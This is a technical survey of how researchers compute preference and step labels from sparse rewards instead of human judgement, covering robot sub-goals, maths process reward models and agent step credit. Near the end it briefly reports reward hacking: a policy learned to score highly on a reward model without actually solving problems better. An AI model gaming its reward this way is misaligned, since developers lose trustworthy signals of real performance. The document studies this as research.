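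The paper suggests extra rewards for safe attempts. If the penalty for a collision is 1 point, the two attempts tie at −3, and the safe one wins only if the penalty is larger. Someone therefore has to decide how much delay people would accept to avoid a collision, and that judgement has to come from outside the sparse reward. The simulator would also have to record collisions that happen between checks, because the current rule uses only the arm's position when each sub-goal's time runs out.

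They also suggest a second value function that steers the higher-level policy towards safe sub-goals. This would only partly help, because a safe sub-goal doesn't guarantee a safe route to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends filtering individual actions for safety.

A collision penalty would also undermine hindsight corrections. Liu and Jing point out that a correction based only on where the lower level ended up requires a reward that doesn't depend on the route. In their example, two policies reach the same sub-goal but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, so the sub-goal reached doesn't determine the reward. They are criticizing an older method called HAC and mention PIPER only in passing. PIPER's plain rule meets the condition because it depends only on positions.

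With a collision penalty, the same sub-goal, chosen in the same state, could lead to a penalized collision or a clean movement, depending on how well the lower-level policy steered at the time. A reward model that scores only the state, the sub-goal and the final goal would learn an average of the two outcomes, and that average would go out of date as the steering improved. Human labels alone wouldn't solve this, because people who marked down collisions would create the same problem.

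### Keeping to a sub-goal for too long

Another criticism from October 2026 applies whether the labels come from humans or from task reward. In PIPER and DIPPER, the higher-level policy can't choose a new sub-goal until the 7 to 15 steps for the current one are over, even if the block has slipped. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the resulting suboptimality into two parts.

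In the paper's example on a small grid, every step subtracts 1 point. A policy that keeps to each sub-task until it ends needs 12 steps on average. If the same policy may choose again at every step, it needs 11, and if it is also trained to act that way, it needs 8. A policy trained to choose at every step but then forced to finish each sub-task needs 14, the most of the four.

The gains on simulated robots varied widely. Liu and Jing let policies trained with HAC choose a new sub-goal at every step, with no further training. On a task where a four-legged robot must reach random targets, the success rate rose from 49% to 72%. On three other tasks, including one with a robot arm, it rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

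PIPER and DIPPER beat HAC on the harder tasks, but part of their lead could come from how HAC was run rather than how it learned. The same change might also help PIPER and DIPPER, and testing this would require no new labels. Training for free choice would be more work, because the sparse rule scores an attempt only when a sub-goal's time is up.

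## Sub-goals compared by people

PIPER and DIPPER rank sequences of sub-goals by where the robot was at each check, without using human judgments of whether a sub-goal was a sensible place to aim for. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked people for these judgments in *MENTOR*, a two-level method they tested on robot arms and in a small maze. They also wrote a script to make the same judgments.

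### Doorways in a four-room maze

The maze, Four Rooms, is a square with a room in each corner. The agent starts in the bottom right room and has to reach a point in the top right room. No door joins those two rooms, so the agent has to go through the two rooms on the left.

An annotator sees a map with two combinations of current position, sub-goal and final goal, and presses 0 or 1 to pick the one that would help the policy more, or 2 to record a tie. A reward model learns from the answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, and its scores become the higher-level policy's reward.

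On the robot-arm tasks, the script prefers whichever sub-goal is closer to the final goal in a straight line. This rule would fail in Four Rooms, where the start is at (0.4, −0.4) and the goal is at (0.25, 0.25). It would prefer a sub-goal at (0.25, −0.05), against the wall below the goal, to one at (−0.3, −0.1), because the first is 0.30 from the goal and the second is 0.65 away. But an agent at the first sub-goal still has nearly the whole route ahead, while the second is about halfway along the route.

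Zhou and colleagues therefore wrote a separate formula for positions $x$ in the maze:

$$r(x)=\begin{cases}-\lVert x-(0,-0.3)\rVert-1 & \text{in the bottom right room}\\ -\lVert x-(-0.3,0)\rVert-0.6 & \text{in the bottom left room}\\ -\lVert x-(0,0.3)\rVert-0.3 & \text{in the top left room}\\ -\lVert x-(0.25,0.25)\rVert & \text{in the top right room}\end{cases}$$

The first three reference points are evidently the doorways. In each room, the score is minus the distance to the next doorway, and the constant roughly accounts for the rest of the route. The sub-goal below the goal now scores −1.35 and the one halfway along scores −0.70, so the script ranks the halfway one higher, as a person who knows the map would.

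Whoever wrote this formula had to know where the doorways were and in what order to pass through them, so a person had already picked the best sub-goals before the program computed any labels. The task reward is given only for reaching the goal, so it couldn't have ranked these two sub-goals.

The constants are also slightly inconsistent. A sub-goal just short of the second doorway scores −0.61 and one just beyond it scores −0.72, so the script ranks the one short of the doorway higher. An annotator would presumably prefer the one beyond it.

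### Does MENTOR separate people from the script?

People and the script disagreed on 10% to 20% of labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to human error, but some of it may come from flaws in the script like the one at the second doorway. They don't report how often annotators agreed with each other, which would help distinguish human error from script flaws.

No result in the paper shows a difference in training between human labels and those computed by the script. In Four Rooms and on a block-pushing task, policies learned faster with either kind of label than with none. But the human-label result comes from one training run per task, while the computed-label result is an average of five. One run is especially weak evidence in Four Rooms, where the start and goal never change, so the success rate can jump from 0% to 100% at once. Zhou and colleagues conclude that computed labels could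 stand in for human ones in their other experiments. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a sizeable difference between the two kinds of label.

The method's design makes such a difference harder to see. The labels affect only the higher-level policy, while the lower-level policy learns to reach sub-goals from its own sparse reward. Another component keeps the sub-goals within reach by estimating how many steps separate two places and penalising any sub-goal beyond a limit. The limit starts at 5% of an attempt's length, rises when the lower-level policy reaches at least 60% of its sub-goals, and falls when it reaches fewer than 30%.

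The limit on how far to go at once is necessary because people may favour sub-goals near the final goal, whether or not the robot can reach them yet. The script has the same weakness on the arm tasks, where it uses only the distance between the sub-goal and the goal. Without the limit, the higher-level policy in Four Rooms soon set most of its sub-goals in the goal's room, before the agent could get there.

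A small number of labels was enough to speed up training. Without labels, training took about 3,520 attempts on average to reach full success. Ten labels every 100 attempts, about 180 in total, cut this to about 1,820. Fifty labels every 25 attempts, roughly 2,800 in total, cut it to about 1,410. The paper discusses these results as the effect of human feedback, but it also says that the script provided the labels unless the text states otherwise, and the text doesn't do so here.

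### Answers that only direct exploration

In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) ask people the simpler question of which of two states is closer to the goal. They do not use the answers to train the policy.

The program uses the answers to train a model that estimates each visited state's distance from the goal. It then picks a visited state at random and sends the robot back to it. The probability of picking a state with estimated distance $d$ is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$, so a larger $\alpha$ more strongly favors states that the model estimates are close to the goal. With $\alpha=1$ and two states at estimated distances 1 and 3, the program picks the farther one about one time in eight. Once there, the robot moves at random for a while and may reach a new state.

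The policy learns from the recordings by hindsight, treating movements that took the arm from A to B as an example of how to get there. This is true whatever anyone said about B, so a wrong answer wastes exploration time but doesn't teach a false lesson. (Copying movements that happened to arrive doesn't by itself favour the shortest route, though Torne and colleagues call the resulting policies optimal.)

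They tested this in their own version of Four Rooms by adding random errors to the distances from which a program computed its answers. With large errors, the model learned to score three places as close to the goal, though only one was. A policy rewarded for getting closer by the model's estimate could have settled at a wrong one. The robot instead explored around all three and learned to reach each, including the real goal. Larger errors slowed training but did not prevent success.

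An agent still needs some guidance. On a floor with nine rooms, an agent that learned by hindsight alone headed straight for the goal and into a wall. It had practised reaching places in other rooms, but what it learned there didn't extend to going round the wall. An agent that explored the places it had visited least found the goal, but only after going through every room.

The table compares ways of using the same dense reward. The first two columns show results from training on labels computed from the reward, and the third shows results from training on the reward directly. Each number is the distance left to the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The scales differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

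| Task | Labels direct exploration | Labels train a reward model | Direct training on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

On the two building tasks, the reward was nearly useless for direct training, but labels computed from it were good enough to guide exploration. The method in the first column also benefits from hindsight learning, which the methods in the other two columns lack, so the way the labels are used doesn't explain the whole gap.

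### The kitchen crowd

In the main test with people, 109 volunteers labelled images of a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The volunteers were acquaintances of the research team and lived in 13 countries. They saw a video of a successful attempt and were asked for 30 labels each, which took under two minutes on average. The robot learned better from their 2,678 labels than from computed labels.

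Torne and colleagues suggest that the crowd's answers contained more information than their "simplistic reward function". This is plausible because, until the sliding cabinet is open, the score depends only on how near the arm is to it and how far it has opened. A kitchen with the microwave already open therefore scores no higher than one with everything shut. A person can give credit for the microwave, but the paper doesn't check whether the volunteers did.

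The crowd's labels also worked better than 1,670 labels from only four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of annotators does no harm. But the crowd gave 60% more labels, and the extra labels could have made up for some harm from disagreement. Disagreement should do little harm with this method anyway, because if half the crowd would open the microwave first and half the cabinet, the robot explores from both kinds of state.

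The researchers also taught a real robot arm to draw the letter U, a task for which they had no reward function. The policy started from five imperfect demonstrations, and one annotator gave 150 labels over six hours of training. Two people measured success by scoring the drawings from 0 to 10.

### Where people put their own sub-goals

Annotators in these studies judged sub-goals or states that a robot had already produced. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) studies which sub-goals people choose for themselves. Its theory is that a good sub-goal makes a route easier to plan without making it much longer. Someone walking from work to the post office might go via a familiar café because both halves of the trip are easy to plan.

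For a planner at place $s$ considering sub-goal $z$, the formula is

$$R(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\left[-(\text{steps from } s \text{ to } z)-(\text{search time})\right]$$

The value of a trip is the sum over its legs. Suppose every place has three onward roads, and the planner tries every route of the right length. A direct six-step trip means searching 3⁶ = 729 routes, so its value is −6 − 729 = −735. Going through a café four steps from each end takes eight steps but only 81 + 81 = 162 routes, for a value of −170. The café wins even though the walk is longer. (Counting one unit of search as costly as one step is a simplification in the theory.)

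Path length alone often isn't enough to choose a sub-goal. Passing through any place on a shortest route adds no steps, so a scripted teacher that counted only steps would rate all those places equally. Differences in planning effort break these ties.

To test the theory, Correa and colleagues recruited 952 people online and kept the 806 who navigated efficiently enough. Each person learned one of 30 maps, which all had eight places but connected them differently. The places appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so straight-line distance on the screen didn't help. During a trip, people saw only the connections from their current place. After every four trips, they saw the whole map.

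After 60 practice trips, each person answered two questions about ten new trips. One was "Choose a location you would visit along the way", and the other asked directly which location they would set as a sub-goal. The two questions gave almost the same results, with a 0.98 correlation in how often people chose each location.

The table converts the published fit statistics into the typical probability that each rule gave to the answer people chose.

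| Rule | "Visit along the way" | "Set as a sub-goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 14% |
| How often the person had visited the place | 20% | 17% |
| Path cost plus planning cost | 21% | 20% |
| Share of shortest routes through the place | 22% | 20% |

The trade-off predicted choices better than the two rival theories of why people use sub-goals, but only modestly better than chance. One reason is that it gives each place a single value for the whole map, regardless of which trip the question was about.

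A simpler rule, which chooses the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places, did even slightly better. Correa and colleagues think people may use something like this rule as a shortcut for estimating how much computation planning takes, but they say that applying it exactly takes more work than their participants were probably doing.

The answers are also self-reports, given minutes after the practice trips. When a practice trip had several equally short routes, people had taken one through the sub-goal they later reported 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% expected by chance, so the link between their answers and their routes is real but small. The published version of *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* adds that people read on the practice screen that setting sub-goals might help. This probably had more effect on whether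 they used sub-goals than on which ones they chose.

The study does not directly address robots, but it gives a reason to doubt human sub-goal labels. If people choose sub-goals that make a route easier for them to plan, those may not be the ones a robot can most easily learn to reach. In Four Rooms, the simple rule selects the doorways because every route between rooms passes through one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compared doorway sub-goals set by hand with sub-goals chosen by the algorithm. Training with the doorways took about twice as long, and the final path was about ten steps longer.

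### Progress through a demonstration

A person can also show sub-goals by doing the task. Torne and colleagues turn a demonstration into comparisons by assuming that every state is closer to the goal than the states before it. A 100-step demonstration gives 5,050 comparisons without asking the person to compare anything.

*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. Its program treats every frame of a demonstration as a sub-goal and measures how far a robot has progressed through the frames in order.

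At each moment, the program compares the robot's camera image with each frame and gives the match a closeness between 0 and 1. It also keeps a coverage score for each frame, which measures how well the robot has passed through all the frames up to that one. The new coverage is the larger of two numbers:

- the coverage the frame already had a moment ago
- the previous frame's coverage now, multiplied by the robot's closeness to this frame now

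Progress is the coverage of the second-to-last frame multiplied by the current closeness to the last one. Suppose a demonstration has three frames, and a robot matches them in turn with closeness 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Its progress at the end is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. If it skips the middle stage and reaches a closeness of only 0.1 to that frame, its final progress is 0.08, even though it ends in the same place. Both attempts would get the same sparse reward.

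The program subtracts each segment's starting progress from its final progress and labels the segment with the larger gain as preferred. This has the same form as negative regret for a segment that earns no reward, with progress in place of the optimal value. When the researchers added up progress over the segment instead, a segment in which the robot sat still late in an attempt could outrank one in which it was advancing early on. The success rate for lifting a cube was 32% with the sums and 97% with the differences.

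The method improved robot-arm policies that started at about 40% success. With one type of policy, success after training was 97% for lifting a cube, 89% for moving a can, 72% for placing a nut on a rod, 59% for a two-arm handover and 56% for assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. Luu and colleagues report that the method matched labels computed from the reward on the first three tasks, which have dense rewards, except when the other type of policy was used on the nut task. It did better than those labels on the last two tasks, which they attribute to sparse rewards that leave most pairs nearly tied.

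The method also improved a large pretrained robot model that follows written instructions. With five demonstrations and 20 recorded attempts for each of ten tasks, it raised average success from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for imitating the demonstrations and the successful attempts.

None of these tests included human preference labels; they measured the labels' accuracy against the benchmark's reward. The results support using demonstrations in place of a hand-written reward, but they don't show whether people would rank the segments the same way.

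People supply a lot of information through demonstrations in the method that Luu and colleagues call unsupervised. A person steering the arm shows the task's stages, their order, what each looks like and when the task is finished. The main experiments used about 120 demonstrations for most tasks, with 10 to 40 of them as references for scoring. In one test, the researchers removed all demonstrations from the training data and success still rose on two of three tasks, but the program still computed its labels by comparing the robot with human demonstrations.

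The researchers also chose the shortest demonstrations as references, which builds in a preference for speed. This could have excluded slower demonstrations in which the operator kept the can well clear of the bin's edge.

Demonstrators don't all work the same way, so the program scores each segment against every reference and keeps the highest score. Averaging the scores instead lowered success on the nut task from 72% to 53%, presumably because it penalised a robot for following one valid strategy and not the others. Taking the highest score gives credit for any strategy shown in a reference, but it doesn't measure which strategy people would prefer. The demonstrations for four of the five tasks came from operators of mixed skill, and a robot that copies a clumsy operator can score as well as one that copies an expert.

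## Steps in mathematical reasoning labelled from the final answer

A language model that solves a maths problem in writing also passes through sub-goals, since each step should establish something that later steps can use. The task reward usually depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. Researchers have tried to label the steps from this sparse reward, much as they did for the robot arms. For maths, though, people have also labelled hundreds of thousands of steps, so the computed labels can be compared with human ones.

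These labels usually mark a single step as right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from them to score each step. (An outcome reward model scores the whole solution.) Comparing the scores gives preferences between steps or solutions.

### What people labelled

The standard human dataset is PRM800K, built at OpenAI and presented in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards a particular route. They marked a step positive if it was correct, was easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

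Each labeller first had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so the dataset reflects the researchers' standard more closely than labels from an unscreened crowd would. The researchers mostly had labellers check solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the reward model must have missed at least one mistake in each.

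In testing, the finished reward model picked one solution out of many for each problem, and a program checked the answer. Its pick was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. On 234 newer exam questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both kinds of training. Training on step labels again gave better results. Collecting that many labels from people would have cost too much, so the large reward model supplied them. The paper's cleanest evidence for human step labels therefore comes from labels produced by a model trained to imitate them.

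Whether step labels are worth collecting depends on whether the steps need to be correct or only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that feedback on final answers was enough to achieve a low rate of wrong answers on grade-school problems, but that a low rate of wrong steps required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it.

### Labelling a step by what comes after it

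Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, proposed an approximation that needs only the known answer. They cut a solution off after a step and have a language model, the completer, finish it several times. If $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the answers it reaches and $a^*$ is the correct one, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N},\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

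Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 210. One solution pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on, then wrongly states that each pair adds up to 20, when 1 + 20 = 21. Three of eight completions correct the error and reach 210. Another solution starts by stating that the sum equals the number of ways to choose two people from 21. That is true, but a weak model completing the solution usually can't use this fact and reaches 210 only once.

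| Step | Person's label | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Each pair adds up to 20" | Wrong | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| "The sum is the number of ways to choose two people from 21" | Correct | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

The wrong step gets a higher soft label than the correct one, and both get a hard label of "correct". The hard labels also depend partly on chance. If the observed success rates are the true ones, eight new completions would all fail about 34% of the time after the correct step, but only about 2% of the time after the wrong one.

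The soft label estimates the value of a partial solution, in the same sense that a position on the delivery grid has a value. The grid value assumes perfect play, but the soft label depends on how well one fallible model completes the solution. *SCAN* (2025) makes this point about reward models trained on such labels, which learn the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer from a given step. The PRM800K labellers judged whether the step itself was correct, which doesn't depend on who finishes the solution.

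A better completer only partly closes this gap, because it fails less often after correct steps but also recovers from more of the wrong ones. A perfect completer would recover from any mistake, so every step would get the label 1.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also criticizes step labels that depend on the choice of completer, since that choice should not affect whether a step is correct. It corrects the labels partly by using the reward model's confidence, which improved detection of wrong steps by up to 27 points on a 100-point scale.

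Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had judged by hand. With four completions per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard label was right for 86% of the steps. Its accuracy fell with more completions, because more wrong steps then led to at least one correct answer, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. The 86% figure is probably too high for the dataset as a whole, because the 160 steps came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and the dataset's own labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight completions.

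The labels were still useful for training. Training with a reward for each step improved Mistral-7B, a small model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with one learned reward per solution raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Reward models trained on completion labels also picked correct MATH answers more often than those trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data, from models more like the one they were testing.

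### The Qwen comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares completions, a judging model and people as sources of step labels. The team had labelled its own data with completions and found that the resulting reward model was poor at locating mistakes.

One study labelled the steps in 860,000 solutions using eight completions per step. It then had a general language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step in the same solutions. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four datasets: these two, the public Math-Shepherd data, and PRM800K.

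In the first test, best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions and a program checks that solution's final answer. The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of problems, from grade-school to Olympiad level.

The second test was ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for which experts with doctoral-level maths marked the first wrong step, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in flawed solutions and its accuracy at passing flawless ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything.

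| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | GSM8K (F1) | MATH (F1) | OlympiadBench (F1) | Omni-MATH (F1) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

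The reward model trained on human labels was the best at locating errors, even though it had the least training data and its dataset, PRM800K, covers only MATH problems. The model trained on Qwen completion labels scored highest on best-of-8, but the differences were small, and none of the four reward models beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2.

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same solutions. Completion labels did better on grade-school problems but much worse on Olympiad problems, as one would expect if a completer often fails on hard problems whether or not the step is correct. On Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on Qwen's completion labels correctly located the error in only 12% of flawed solutions and rejected nearly half of the flawless ones.

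The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret, because people and the program labelled different solutions, written by different models. Each kind of label also did best on the test that shares its standard. Best-of-8 uses the final-answer check that produced the completion labels, and ProcessBench uses human judgement. Computed labels had a similar advantage when researchers scored walking robots on the task reward.

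### Why a good final answer can hide bad step labels

Best-of-8 gives a model no credit for noticing a mistake in a solution that still reaches the right answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with the right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

A solution with two mistakes that cancel out reaches the right answer, while one that is sound until an error in its last line does not. A label computed from the final answer therefore marks the first as better. A reward model that detects the early mistake in the first solution may choose the second and be marked wrong. A model that ignores the steps and only recognises a plausible answer is marked right for choosing the first.

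Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions that had flawed steps but correct final answers. On the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of cases and the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. They also examined several publicly released reward models. Four of these gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were partly scoring the final answer.

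A later experiment shows that best-of-8 barely distinguishes between process reward models. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran it with ten such models on three sets of problems, and all ten averaged between 60.0 and 60.8. The ten included the original Math-Shepherd model and the final model from the Qwen paper, which Zhang and colleagues had measured at 31.5 and 73.5 respectively on ProcessBench.

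The best way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution depends on what the scores estimate. If each score is the chance that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But completion scores all estimate the chance of the same event, reaching the right answer. Three scores of 0.5 in a row still mean a roughly even chance of reaching it, but their product is 0.125. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on completion labels did better when only the last score was used, while models trained on labels from humans or a judging model did better with the product or the minimum.

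The paper's final model used no human step labels. A solution was kept for training only if the completions and the judging model gave the same location for the first error. In the first trial of this filter, about 40% of the data remained, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the judging model's full set. The final model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 for a model trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The paper is therefore strong evidence against using completion labels alone, but not against computed step labels in general. OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger judge, scored higher still, at 87.9, when prompted to check the solutions with no special training for the task.

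People don't always agree on where the first error is. Three experts judged each solution considered for ProcessBench, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three of the five gave the same answer, which removed about 30% of solutions. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%. ProcessBench scores therefore exclude the solutions that experts disagreed about most.

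Some of that debate is probably about how much a solution has to show. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) were instructed to fail a proof that omits heavy algebra or calls a non-obvious step trivial, but to forgive a small, easily fixed slip. Completion labels can't reflect such a rule, because a completer may well reach the right answer after a skipped step.

### Step rewards with no step labels at all

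Running eight completions after every step is expensive, and several newer methods avoid it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains only on whether whole solutions are correct, but writes the score of a solution $y$ in a special form:

$$r(y)\ \propto\ \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the solution $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the model. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its words, so the score splits into one part per step. A step scores well if training has made it more likely. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, which suggests that they contain little information beyond what the final answers provide.

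*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that keeps updating such a reward model while the policy trains. PRIME uses only problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail.

Gadetsky and colleagues also do not use final answers. They insert a "correct" mark after each step before a suspected error and a "wrong" mark after the error, then measure the probability a language model assigns to these marks. The model scores many solutions in one prompt, which worked better than scoring them separately. A reward model is then trained to find the error positions that score highest.

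Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unlabelled reward model with one that had the same design and the same PRM800K solutions, but also the human labels. The two did equally well on best-of-8, though this means little because the range was so narrow. They differed in reinforcement learning. With the human-label reward model, the policy soon learned to get high scores without solving problems better, a failure known as reward hacking. This happened to Qwen2.5-Math-7B within 50 training iterations. With the unlabelled reward model, the same policy trained to the end and did better than it did when trained on final answers alone. Both reward models eventually failed on a third, less specialised policy, and Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why theirs is more robust. They also concede that it may be worse at locating errors than the best reward models trained with labels.

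Some researchers therefore give the final answer priority over step scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores can reward fluent solutions that reach a wrong answer. It uses the scores to compare attempts with the same outcome, so that a wrong solution doesn't earn credit just for reading well.

A formal checker can label some steps without human annotators or completions. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate logical claim and uses the program Z3 to test whether it follows. This method checks whether the step is valid, as a person would, but it works only for problems that can be written formally.

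### Agents that use tools

A language-model agent works through a task by taking actions such as searching the web, editing a file or changing a booking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate its correctness from the outcome of the attempt.

The GiGPO method compares actions taken in the same situation. Suppose eight attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Four open product A, and three of them succeed, while the other four open product B, and one succeeds. The average success rate is 0.5, so opening A gets a credit of 0.25 and opening B gets −0.25, before any rescaling. This is close to a completion label, but it uses attempts the agent has made anyway as the completions.

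This method has the same weakness. Product B may have been the right choice, and three agents may have made a mistake later at the checkout. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a step's credit when the results vary mainly because of what happened later, and reports consistent improvements on three sets of agent tasks. *Gated-BEPO* (2026) builds a graph from the attempts and relies more on the outcome of the whole attempt when the estimate for a step is unreliable.

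Neither adjustment adds information when every attempt fails. *My FAULT* (2026) points out that GiGPO's outcome credit then disappears. This is the same problem with ties that the mug robot had. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead has a general model judge each step directly and adds that judgement to the credit from outcomes.

To see what outcomes don't show, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label each of 8,509 steps in *AgentProcessBench* as correct, neutral or wrong. The steps came from 1,000 attempts by five models. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that leads nowhere, such as opening a valid link to a page that is down.

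| Tasks | Wrong steps in successful attempts | Correct steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| Series of tool calls (BFCL) | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 47.3% |

A program that gave every step the same label as the attempt it belongs to would mislabel all of these. The failed attempts matter most because they contain many good steps that the program would penalise.

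Two people labelled each attempt and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They saw official solutions and labels from three language models, and they followed a rule to mark every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrects that error. A separate group relabelled 100 attempts without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier without biasing it much. That seems fair, but some of the agreement clearly comes from the solutions, model labels and rule.

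An agent that operates a computer can finish its task and still do lasting harm through a wrong step, such as sending a mistaken email or deleting a file. *CUARewardBench* (2025) had people check for harmful side effects, even though a script could already test for success. People also marked bad actions in successful attempts and good ones in failed attempts.

Human step labels are also useful for teaching models to judge. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of their labelled attempts, and its agreement with people on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. They also showed that judging steps can help to choose between attempts. On GAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked a successful attempt out of eight for 56.6% of tasks when it judged only the outcome, and for 64.2% when it also considered the steps. The published percentages all fit a test of 53 tasks, which would make that improvement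 four tasks.

How far such judgements can replace people's may depend on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions. The researchers labelled 50 attempts by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. A more advanced model separately audited the labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added anything new and useful.

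## Image masks and software tests: tasks with a checkable answer

A solution to a maths problem can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so the final answer is an incomplete reference. Image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to which object, has a more complete reference because a correct mask gives the answer for every pixel. In *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement*, Jang, Kim and Yoon (2026) computed preference labels from such masks and then checked the labels against people's choices.

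### Choosing between two outlines

The aim was to adapt general segmentation models to specialised images such as chest X-rays, aerial photographs and corroded steel. Drawing a correct mask for these images takes an expert's time, but choosing the better of two masks takes seconds. The models accept the name of an object in ordinary words, and different phrasings, such as "A photo of a small crack" and "There is a crack in the scene", can produce different outlines of the same crack. For each image, a program tries 14 phrasings, finds the region where the resulting masks vary most, and picks the two masks that differ on the most pixels there. The annotator then chooses the one that better matches the intended object within that region.

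In the training experiments, a program answered by computing an overlap score called intersection over union. If $P$ is the set of pixels in the proposed mask and $M$ the set in the correct one, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap M|}{|P\cup M|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect mask and 0 for one that misses the object entirely. The program labels the mask with the higher score as preferred. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels of the region, and the model produces three masks.

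| Mask | Object pixels covered | Extra pixels | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 8 | 0.83 |
| B | 92 | 12 | 0.82 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 0.64 |

Few people would dispute that A is better than C. A scores only 0.01 higher than B, however, and B finds slightly more of the object. An engineer looking for cracks in a bridge might prefer B and accept the extra false alarms. The program labels A as better in both pairs, with the same certainty.

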